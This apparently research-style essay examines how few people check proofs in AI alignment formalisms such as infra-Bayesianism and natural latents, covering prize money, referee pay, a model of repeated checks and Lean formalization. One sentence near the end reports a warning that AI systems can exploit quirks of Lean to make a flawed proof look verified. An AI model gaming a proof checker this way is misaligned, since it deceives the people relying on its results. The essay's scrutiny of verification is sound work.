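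The May conjecture is therefore false as stated. The commenter suggested a possible repair that would allow Ω a larger error when the observables share more information. Under that rule, a copy of all the Xᵢ might qualify. The sponsors had said they might pay for a counterexample, but the thread shows no reply from them to this one. The $500 offer for a proof still stands, so anyone who starts the problem without reading the comments could spend weeks trying to prove something false.

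### Money for explanations

Two years earlier, Wentworth had paid for an explanation of infra-Bayesianism. He suspected that the theory was ordinary game theory in needlessly abstract language. On this view, the set of environments is convex simply because Murphy, the agent's imagined opponent, can choose among them at random. In *$500 Bounty/Contest* (2023), he offered $500 for a translation of the main definitions and results into game-theoretic terms, or for an explanation of where the comparison fails.

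He ran it as a contest to avoid arguing with people who had written something he didn't want. Entrants had about five weeks, and he would divide the money as he saw fit. He entered his own three-paragraph sketch as a baseline, so that nobody would be paid for an explanation that added nothing to it. He admitted that $500 probably wouldn't cover the work. Four commenters added $980. Someone who had looked closely at the theory later told one of them that it might not be very insightful, and that commenter expected to be disappointed.

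No entry did exactly what Wentworth had asked. According to *Result of the bounty contest to explain infra-Bayes* (2023), he gave 75% of the pool, or $1,110, to David Matolcsi for a non-technical introduction. Wentworth called it the best conceptual explanation he had seen, but it contained no mathematics and didn't connect the ideas to any.

The contest was unlikely to produce a check of the proofs, because Wentworth had told entrants to state the results and skip the measure theory. The winner, Matolcsi, didn't need training in the theory, because he had published his long critical review of it nearly a month before the contest began. The prize paid him for an accessible account.

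### A $50,000 prize with one entry

In September 2022, ALTER, an Israeli organization that employs researchers on Kosoy's program, had announced a much larger prize of $50,000 for the best substantial contribution to the learning-theoretic agenda, the wider program that includes infra-Bayesianism. An entry needed a new theorem that was difficult to prove, or an unexpected definition with many natural properties. Kosoy gave the definition of an infradistribution, with the theorems about it, as an example of work that would have qualified when it was new.

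Kosoy would choose three finalists, and four judges would each score them from 0 to 4. The winner needed at least 12 of the 16 possible points. According to the copy of ALTER's announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, the judges were Kosoy, Alexander Appel, Adam Shimi and Daniel Filan. Kosoy and Appel had created the theory, Shimi had summarized it and Filan had interviewed Kosoy about it. These were sensible choices, but judges couldn't enter, and neither could ALTER's employees or board members, so the rules excluded Kosoy and Appel, the two people most likely to prove a new theorem in the field.

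Contestants had more than a year to enter. ALTER received one submission, decided that it wasn't good enough, and awarded nothing. That entry must be "My submission to the ALTER Prize", which a user named Lorxus posted on LessWrong the day before the deadline. The post had no comments. Two months earlier, Lorxus had published a 12,000-word exposition of infra-Bayesianism with a lot of mathematics, too late for Wentworth's contest.

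Kosoy's main purpose was to find people to hire. She wanted researchers who could work with little guidance, so she promised no mentoring, though she offered to comment on well-written proposals and answer technical questions. This may be a good way to select experts, but it does little to train new ones. A newcomer would have had to learn the theory alone and then prove something difficult, with no assurance of being paid for either.

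### Paying people to learn

Dovetail, a group that does mathematical research on agents, pays people while they learn. Its money comes from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. In August 2025, Dovetail advertised ten-week fellowships paid at a rate of £36,000 a year, with the possibility of extending some fellowships to a full year. It wanted applicants who could handle graduate-level mathematics but didn't expect them to know the field. Before the final decision, it paid each remaining candidate £200 to spend six to ten hours on a research proposal.

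Dovetail says people need about six weeks to learn enough to see how the concepts relate to the research problems. At the 2025 rate, those weeks cost about £4,150 for a full-time fellow, several times the value of either natural latents bounty. That leaves only four weeks of the ten-week fellowship. Dovetail warns that even ten weeks is usually too short for new results and asks only for a write-up of some kind. Checking an existing proof would suit such a short period, since the fellow doesn't first have to find a theorem.

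In its 2026 notice, Dovetail raised the pay to £30 an hour, or £62,400 a year, and limited the fellowship to UK residents because of the funder's conditions. Fellows had to finish by mid-August, and Dovetail could extend fellowships only if it found the money, so a reader it had trained might have to stop soon after becoming useful.

ARIA also supported a cheaper course in learning theory. According to Gergely and Kōshin in *Announcement* (2025), it grew out of a set of hard problems for a 2024 workshop. They decided to teach the material needed to solve those problems, realized this would take a long time, and began with a six-week trial in March 2025. Gergely Szucs, a mathematician who had worked with Kosoy for two years, gave the lectures. Each week had an hour of lecture, an hour of discussion and about two hours of problems. Applicants had to submit solutions to two entry questions.

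Participants paid $200 and could earn it all back by completing the course, with $25 refunded for each week attended and $50 at the end. The refund gave them a reason to keep attending but didn't pay for their time. The 24 hours of teaching covered standard subjects such as bandits and sample complexity (the number of examples a learner needs). These would help someone read the newer infra-Bayesian papers on bandits, but the course stopped well before belief functions, whose proofs most need readers.

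The organizers have no plans to run it again. In *Lectures on statistical learning theory for alignment*, Vanessa Kosoy links to the recordings, notes and homework, and suggests that people who feel ready for research apply to work with her through the PIBBSS fellowship. Future students can use the material at almost no further cost, but they won't have weekly discussions of their solutions.

### Paying referees

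By 2026 alignment theory also had peer-reviewed venues that offered to pay directly for checks. ILIAD, a conference series on the subject, published refereed proceedings for its 2025 meeting, ODYSSEY. *An Alignment Journal* lists payments of $200 for a useful review, another $200 for an excellent one, and $100 for a "reviewer abstract", a public summary of a paper's strengths and weaknesses. The average cost was about $850 per paper. Reviewers sent first reports promptly but were slower to respond afterward, when they would have been discussing possible errors with the authors.

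One ODYSSEY paper, by Demski, used ideas from Cartesian frames and finite factored sets to study when a decision procedure would choose to modify itself. Daniel Herrmann, a reviewer who had co-authored the 2021 paper on Cartesian frames, wrote its public abstract. He cautioned that the formalism was dense and that the theorems relied on strong assumptions that needed careful scrutiny. This is useful advice, but readers can't tell from it which proofs he or the other reviewers worked through. The organizers hadn't asked reviewers to say. One sentence listing the proofs they worked through would make these abstracts much stronger evidence that a proof is correct.

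The Alignment Journal, which began inviting submissions in September 2026, planned to pay more. As a starting point, its founders proposed $100 plus $20 per page, with double pay for an excellent review and bonuses for speed and for the reviewer abstract. A standard review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week early, would earn $600. The page count excludes appendices, where authors often put long proofs. A referee who checked 40 pages of proofs in an appendix could therefore earn no more than one who skipped them, unless the editor rated the review excellent for the extra work. The founders say long appendices may need special rules.

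Authors can suggest referees, but editors will usually invite at most one of them. The founders also planned to announce each submission publicly once it passed an initial screening, so that any researcher could volunteer to review it or nominate someone else. Editors would then judge the volunteers' expertise. The open call might attract someone who already wants to use a result and so has a strong reason to read its proof carefully. The founders were also testing AI models that recommend referees, but very few people understand some formalisms, which limits whom a model can recommend. Some reviewers, including many government employees and foreign students on US education visas, can't accept payment, so the journal planned to let them direct the money to a charity.

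### What an hour of checking earns

Gillen and Harwood say they needed about 20 hours to find the flaw in the August 2025 proof. They could not have collected the $500 bounty, because it was closed at the time and they had refuted a theorem used in the proof, not the conjecture itself. The first row of the table shows what they would have earned if the sponsors had paid them anyway. The rates for referees assume that a mathematics paper takes eight to ten hours to referee, the average that journal editors gave Greiffenhagen.

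| Payment | Work | Pay per hour |
|---|---|---|
| $500 bounty | 20 hours to reach the flaw | $25 |
| $500 bounty | Three months of full-time work by two people on a proof | about $0.50 |
| Dovetail fellowship, 2025 | Study and research | about £17 |
| Dovetail fellowship, 2026 | Study and research | £30 |
| ODYSSEY, average review at $300 | 8 to 10 hours | $30 to $38 |
| Alignment Journal, proposed $600 review | 8 to 10 hours | $60 to $75 |

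Even $25 overstates the rate, because the two then spent several days verifying what they had found. If each put in three eight-hour days, the rate falls to about $7. The second row is a rough estimate of what the sponsors' own attempt would have paid. At such rates, a bounty can draw attention to a problem but can't pay for the work, so people who take it on need another income or have to enjoy the mathematics.

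### Whether bounties attract checkers

The April and May bounties suggest, but do not establish, that bounties attract provers but not checkers. The April bounty offered money for a new proof or a counterexample, but nothing for finding an error in a proof the sponsors had accepted. It therefore stopped rewarding scrutiny on the day the proof came out, when readers could have helped most. The May bounty attracted a good counterexample, but apparently nobody finished checking it.

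But the April bounty probably helped to recruit the people who found the flaw. Harwood had already commented on the natural latents problems when Dovetail listed both as possible projects for its fellows and suggested his comment as a starting point. He and Gillen meant to try for the bounty, but the sponsors' own proof closed it, so they turned to that proof instead. The reward was gone by then, but by their own account an ARIA grant paid for Harwood's work.

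It is less clear that the cash mattered. In the discussion of *$500 + $500 Bounty Problem*, one person considering the May problem said it appealed to them because it needed little background, had a single precise theorem as its goal, and seemed to have had only a handful of people working on it. They didn't list money as a reason. Gillen and Harwood wanted practice with the proofs. A clearly stated open problem might have attracted the same people without a reward, though the bounty probably helped them notice it.

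A sponsor who wants proofs checked could keep the money on offer for a few months after a proof appears and pay it to the first person who finds a fatal error. Under that rule, Gillen and Harwood would have earned the $500 about eight weeks after the August proof came out.

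## How much confidence a few checks can support

No proof in these formalisms has more than a handful of known checkers. Whether that is enough depends on which errors each checker could have caught, and on whether they would all have missed the same ones.

### Checks and corrections so far

The table counts a correction as serious if it changed a theorem or left it without a proof, so it leaves out misprints and small slips.

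| Work | Known checkers besides the authors | Strongest check | Time to first serious correction | Who found the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infra-Bayesianism (2020) | Gelb | Re-derivation of some results for credal sets | None on record since publication | |
| Cartesian frames (2020) | Kumar | Formalization in HOL4 | None on record | |
| Finite factored sets (2021) | Mayer and his co-authors | A second proof of the main theorem | None on record for the main theorem | |
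| Telephone and generalized Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorems (2021) | Commenters; Jenner, Lang and Chan | Full written proofs | Dates of the first objections unclear; full proofs took about 1.5 years | Commenters |
| Locality theorem for redundant information (2022) | None who reported a result | The author's return to his own sketch | About a year at most | Wentworth |
| Resampling theorem for natural latents (August 2025) | Gillen and Harwood | Numerical test | Eight weeks | Gillen and Harwood |
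| Existence theorem for natural latents (August 2026) | Several commenters | Machine check against an independently written statement | None on record | |

"None on record" means something different in each row. Kumar's finished files would look the same whether he had to fix ten lemmas or none. For infra-Bayesianism, the phrase may only mean that few people checked the proofs. Readers who check a proof and find nothing wrong rarely announce it, so the table probably undercounts clean checks.

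Comment counts don't show how many people have checked the proofs. On the AI Alignment Forum's *Finite Factored Sets* page, Garrabrant's introductory post has 70 comments, while his post on conditional orthogonality, which contains the definition that most needs checking, has two. *A Theory of Structural Independence* (2024) lists the later paper on factored spaces as submitted to the *Journal of Causal Inference*, so referees may also have read that paper. But referees' reports are usually private, so an outsider can't tell which proofs they worked through.

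Work extending finite factored sets has also tested the original theory. In *A reformulation of Finite Factored Sets*, Mayer extended part of the theory to infinite spaces, leaving out conditioning. When he tried to include it, the definition of history failed, and he published the failure on October 2, 2023, as *A counterexample for measurable factor spaces*. Three days later he posted a definition that worked, and in November he posted *The Fundamental Theorem for measurable factor spaces*. Anyone who generalizes a theorem has to check whether each step still holds, which is a good way to find errors in the original proof. Mayer found problems only in the infinite case, which is mild further evidence for the finite theorem.

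### A model of repeated checks

A simple model shows how much a clean check should change a reader's mind. Suppose a proof is wrong with probability e, and each independent check catches an error, if there is one, with probability d. Checkers never object to a correct proof. After n checks that find nothing, the probability that the proof is wrong is

e(1 − d)ⁿ / [e(1 − d)ⁿ + 1 − e].

If 30 of 100 proofs are wrong and each check has a 50% chance of catching the error in a wrong proof, checking every proof once will catch 15 of the wrong ones on average. That leaves 15 wrong proofs among the 85 that passed, so each of those has an 18% chance of being wrong. For proofs that also pass two more checks of each, the chance falls to 5%.

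These inputs are illustrative, because nobody has measured e or d for any of these formalisms. But a starting value of 30% is not absurd for a long argument. If a proof has 20 steps and each has a 2% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is 33%.

The quality of the checks matters more than their number, so one good check is better than three weak ones. If each check has only a 10% chance of catching an error, which may be too high for a skim, there is still a 24% chance that the proof is wrong after three checks find nothing.

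The formula also assumes that the checkers' mistakes are independent. Suppose instead that all the checkers miss the error in 30% of wrong proofs because they share a blind spot. Nine of the 30 wrong proofs then pass any number of checks, and about 2.6 of the other 21 pass three. That leaves about 11.6 wrong proofs among the 81.6 that passed.

| What happened to the proof | Chance that it is wrong |
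|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% |
| One clean check, d = 0.5 | 18% |
| Three clean checks, d = 0.5 | 5% |
| Three clean checks, d = 0.1 | 24% |
| Three clean checks, d = 0.5, 30% chance of a shared blind spot | 14% |
| Unlimited clean checks with the same chance of a blind spot | 11% |
| No reported error, with a 10% chance that one person checked, d = 0.5 | 29% |

When readers share a blind spot, more checks of the same kind soon stop helping, but a different kind of check helps a great deal. If a numerical test or a formalization has a 90% chance of catching the error and does not share their blind spot, passing it cuts the 14% chance of an error to less than 2%.

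The proof in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* is a real example of a shared blind spot. Its two authors and the two readers who later refuted it all overlooked the same approximation, which is standard and usually harmless, and both pairs at first dismissed their numerical counterexamples. In the model, a counterexample that someone explains away counts as a clean check, so the chance of catching an error depends on how people respond to counterexamples as well as on what they check.

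The last row of the table covers the case where nobody has reported an error. If there is only a 10% chance that anybody checked, an error would go unreported 95% of the time, and the lack of a report lowers the probability of an error only from 30% to 29%. The infra-Bayesian proofs about belief functions are roughly in this position. They have gone six years without a reported error, which is reassuring only if people spent some of that time checking them.

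### Errors in ordinary mathematics

Published mathematics gives some idea of what to expect from a field with many more readers. Journals print corrections, but counting them gives only a lower limit on the error rate, since the count includes only errors that someone found and reported.

Many corrections are small repairs. Feintzeig (2018), in *Correction to: Deduction and definability in infinite statistical systems*, admitted that a proposition was false as stated because its proof had assumed that certain sequences were bounded. He fixed it by changing the definition of completeness. Sadovsky and Wyczesany, with a co-author, had claimed that a certain kind of infinite system of inequalities always has a solution, but found that they needed an extra assumption, for example that the system is countable. Such notices make errors look more repairable than they are, because an author who can't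 repair a result may simply stop citing the paper instead of publishing a correction.

Some gaps in proofs take decades to repair. The classification of finite simple groups lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Thomas (2015), in *Rewriting the enormous theorem*, calls its proof the longest in mathematics and describes a group of mathematicians who were rewriting it. The original proof's organizers announced it as complete in the early 1980s, but one large case still had a gap, which Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed in 2004 with well over 1,000 pages.

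In *The Origins and Motivations of Univalent Foundations* (2014), the mathematician Vladimir Voevodsky described finding a false key lemma in one of his own papers. He discovered the error while lecturing on the paper in 1999 and 2000, several years after writing it. Groups of mathematicians had studied the paper in seminars since 1993 and used it in their work, and none had noticed. Voevodsky found a weaker lemma that was enough for the applications. If ten groups had each had an independent 50% chance of catching the error, its chance of surviving would have been about 1 in 1,000. Either each group's chance was much lower than that, or they all trusted the same step.

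The other false result was a theorem Voevodsky had published with Mikhail Kapranov around 1990. In 1998 Carlos Simpson argued that it could not be true, but did not identify the faulty step. Voevodsky kept believing the theorem until 2013. He concluded that people hardly ever check a difficult technical argument in detail if they trust its author and it resembles arguments they know to be correct. Later he devoted much of his work to proof assistants.

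Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis had described the same habits more optimistically in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979). They argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process in which colleagues hear about it, retell it, simplify the proof, generalize the result and use it elsewhere. They thought a theorem that survives this is probably true, even if no one has checked every line. They were arguing against formal verification of computer programs, whose proofs they thought too long and dull for anyone to want to read or discuss.

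Their account explains why a lack of reported errors is stronger evidence for a famous theorem than for a forum post. The main theorem of finite factored sets has been through a small version of this process, with a simplified proof and a generalization. The infra-Bayesian theorems on belief functions have been through almost none of it. Lorell's machine-checked proof is the kind the three distrusted, since even its author hasn't read it closely. But the check against a second, handwritten statement supports the theorem well without anybody retelling the proof, so their argument is weaker now than in 1979. They were still right that such a proof doesn't spread ideas.

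### What formalization has exposed

Translating proofs into a proof assistant gives a less selective picture of published errors, because the assistant checks every step, including those nobody suspected. *Mathematicians found – and fixed – an error in a 60-year-old proof* (Wheeler, 2024) quotes a magazine report about one such error, which Antoine Chambert-Loir found while helping to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem. Mathematicians quickly repaired it.

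In 2026 a formal verification system built by the company Axiom Math flagged a gap in a 1976 paper by the economist Robert Aumann. His theorem says that if two people start from the same beliefs, and each knows the other's current estimate, knows that the other knows, and so on, then their estimates must be equal. According to QOSHE's *Economists have been teaching a broken proof for 50 years* (2026), a repost of a *Fortune* article, Aumann had stated an assumption without proving it. Scott Kominers, who had taught the theorem dozens of times, asked his colleagues, and they replied that Aumann surely knew this. The headline overstates the finding, because every specialist can fill the gap and the theorem still holds.

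Work closer to alignment theory gave a similar result. *Statistical Learning Theory in Lean 4* (Zhang, Lee and Liu, 2026) formalizes a large part of the mathematics used to predict how well a learning system will do on new data, with more than 1,000 theorems and lemmas in about 30,000 lines of code. It reports missing hypotheses and skipped arguments in standard textbooks, but no false theorem. For instance, textbook versions of Dudley's theorem, which bounds the expected maximum of a random process, often omit a condition about integrals or leave the constant unspecified. The formal version includes the condition and gives the constant as 12√2.

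One of their own formal statements, however, is much weaker than it looks. In linear regression with n measurements, noise of size σ and r independent inputs, the theorem is meant to bound the average squared error of a least-squares fit by C₁σ²r/n, with probability at least 1 − exp(−C₂r). This is informative only if C₁ and C₂ are the same for every problem. The Lean statement printed in the paper introduces the two constants after fixing the data, the noise and the method of estimation, so they may depend on all three. Even a method that ignored the data and always predicted a million would satisfy the conclusion, given a large enough C₁. The proof may well use universal constants, but nobody can recover them from the statement. Introducing the constants first would fix this. *AI4SLT*, the conference version, describes the toolbox as "human-verified", which shows how easily people miss such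 a problem even when they know the intended theorem.

These cases suggest that formalizing heavily used mathematics uncovers many omissions and small errors but very few false theorems. That record isn't good evidence about niche formalisms, because people choose famous results to formalize, and decades of use had already removed most of the serious errors from those results.

Formalization could supply better evidence about the niche formalisms themselves, because it now takes far less work. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that AI agents completed the formal proof in 11 days, proving 30,300 theorems on the way. Zhang and colleagues needed about 500 hours of supervised work, or half an hour per theorem. *Scientific American* describes a system that turned a paper on packing spheres in 24 dimensions into about 120,000 lines of Lean code, working only from the paper.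 It also reports that many areas of mathematics still lack the necessary building blocks in Lean. For infra-Bayesianism, someone would have to supply the definitions and check that they mean what Kosoy and Appel intended, which might now be harder than formalizing the proofs.

Machine checks can miss errors too. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits demonstrated a bug that made an invalid proof of the theorem appear checked. The bug affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. Lorell's proof came out before the bug was fixed, so it makes sense to rerun its files on a fixed version, although nothing suggests that they rely on the bug.

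In a discussion archived by the Lean community (2025), Jason Rute wrote that each added axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust. He also warned that AI systems can exploit quirks of Lean to make a proof look believable, though this had been rare so far. In the model, a formal check has a nearly 100% chance of catching a gap in the proof and no chance of catching a wrong definition.

### Whether a wrong proof matters

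Some mathematicians would say that this worry about errors is excessive, because most false lemmas have a true replacement and an experienced researcher's understanding of the subject is more reliable than any single proof. The error that Chambert-Loir found supports them. It concerned a technical tool on which a large later theory depends, but Kevin Buzzard, who leads the project, never doubted that someone could fix it. He reasoned that mathematicians had used the theory so much since the 1970s that they would have noticed a real problem.

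The opposing argument is that some research programs have little besides their theorems. An engineer who derives a formula wrongly will soon build something that doesn't work, but alignment theorists often study agents that don't exist yet, so they won't discover their errors that way. Jenner and colleagues found it worrying that the natural abstractions program had run no major experiments by early 2023, even though Wentworth considered its central claim empirical and had sounded optimistic three times in 2021 about running some soon. If the theorems of such a program are wrong, little remains except the intuitions that came before them.

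Some good examples support the optimists. The telephone theorem needed a better proof and the generalized Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem needed more assumptions, and both got them. The false lemma about factored spaces has an easy replacement. The strongest example is Wentworth and Lorell, who correctly believed that a stochastic natural latent implies a deterministic one before they could prove it, and kept believing it after their proof failed.

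But other claims that had seemed just as natural to them were false. Redundant information does not preserve locality. Resampling does not conserve redundancy, as measured by KL divergence, with any constant. The conjecture about maximal redunds is also false. Their intuition helped them find problems worth studying, but it was not reliable enough to tell the true claims from the false ones.

Repairs also vary in how long they take and how much of the original result they preserve. Lorell took about two weeks to prove the resampling theorem with a different measure of error, in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*. The larger theorem took about another nine months, and its constant was far too large for the program's standard examples, so the conjecture held but lost most of its practical value.

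An error also does more damage the longer it goes unnoticed. When Wentworth and Lorell published the failed proof in August 2025, they expected nearly all of their later work on natural latents to build on it, and they planned to drop the stochastic definition almost entirely. They learned of the flaw after eight weeks, before much depended on the result. If it had lasted as long as the error in Voevodsky's lemma, they might have had to rebuild years of work, with far fewer people available to help.

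So the optimists are right about mathematics that has other support. Buzzard's confidence rested on decades of use. Some of the same confidence is reasonable for finite factored sets, because a second proof and many small examples agree with the first. But that confidence would be unreasonable for a lemma that appears once, in the fourth part of a long argument, and that nobody else has used.

A wrong proof need not be a disaster for a young research program. The first version of Kosoy's theory failed when Appel worked through the details, and that failure led her to infra-Bayesianism. A precise error can be useful in this way, but only if someone finds it. Jenner and colleagues also argued that researchers can't leave finding errors to others unless there are others to do it, and in alignment theory there often aren't.

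### True theorems and real agents

Even a theorem that is certainly true may not apply to the AI systems that motivated it. Checking a proof tests whether the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but researchers need other evidence that a real agent satisfies those assumptions.

The main result about natural latents, for example, concerns two agents who have converged on the same predictions. Wentworth and Lorell allow the conditions on the latents to hold only approximately, but they assume that the predictions agree exactly. Two real systems will never agree exactly, and Wentworth and Lorell found that a small disagreement can make the result fail.

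In an invented example, Alice believes that two files are independent strings of a billion random bits. Bob believes the same, except that he sees a one-in-a-million chance that the second file is a copy of the first. The KL divergence from Alice's distribution to Bob's is about 0.0000014 bits, so by this measure they almost agree.

For Alice, the files have nothing in common, so a constant is a perfect natural latent. It is a terrible one for Bob, because his expected mutual information between the files is about 1,000 bits (a millionth of a billion) and a constant accounts for none of it. He needs a latent that records the shared string if the files match and is blank otherwise. That latent is an excellent one, with errors of only about 0.00002 bits, and it carries about 1,000 bits of information that Alice's lacks.

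The divergence in the other direction, from Bob's distribution to Alice's, is also about 1,000 bits, so a theorem that limited the divergence in both directions might still be possible. But someone who knew only that Alice predicts almost as well with Bob's distribution as with her own could not apply the existing theorem.

Jenner and colleagues raised another difficulty, about how a mind stores information. Some functions are easy to compute but, as far as anyone knows, practically impossible to reverse. The output of such a function may determine the input completely, which makes the two equivalent in information theory, but someone who has the output can't use it to work out the input. Alice's latent may therefore be a function of Bob's, as the theorem guarantees, even though no feasible computation can translate Bob's into Alice's. To read an AI system's concepts, a person needs a translation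 that a computer can perform.

The program's larger claim is that very different minds will learn the same abstractions. In 2023, Jenner and colleagues found no theorem implying this, and advised against treating the existing theorems as significant evidence for most of the program's key claims. A commenter on their review added that a theory about what minds learn has to account for learning, including how much data and computation it takes. The program now has better theorems, based on natural latents, but these describe what follows if two agents have such latents and don't show that training produces them.

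The same limit applies to the other formalisms. Kumar's formalization shows that Garrabrant's definitions of a subagent agree with one another, but it can't show that any of them identifies the parts of a trained AI system that people should worry about. The theorem on finite factored sets is useful for inferring causes only if independent factors produced the data.

How much a reader can rely on such a result depends on both the chance that the theorem is true and the chance that its assumptions fit real AI systems closely enough to matter. If you put these at 95% and 20%, the chance that both hold is 19%. A perfect machine-checked proof would raise that combined chance to 20%, while an experiment that raised the second figure to 40% would raise it to 38%.
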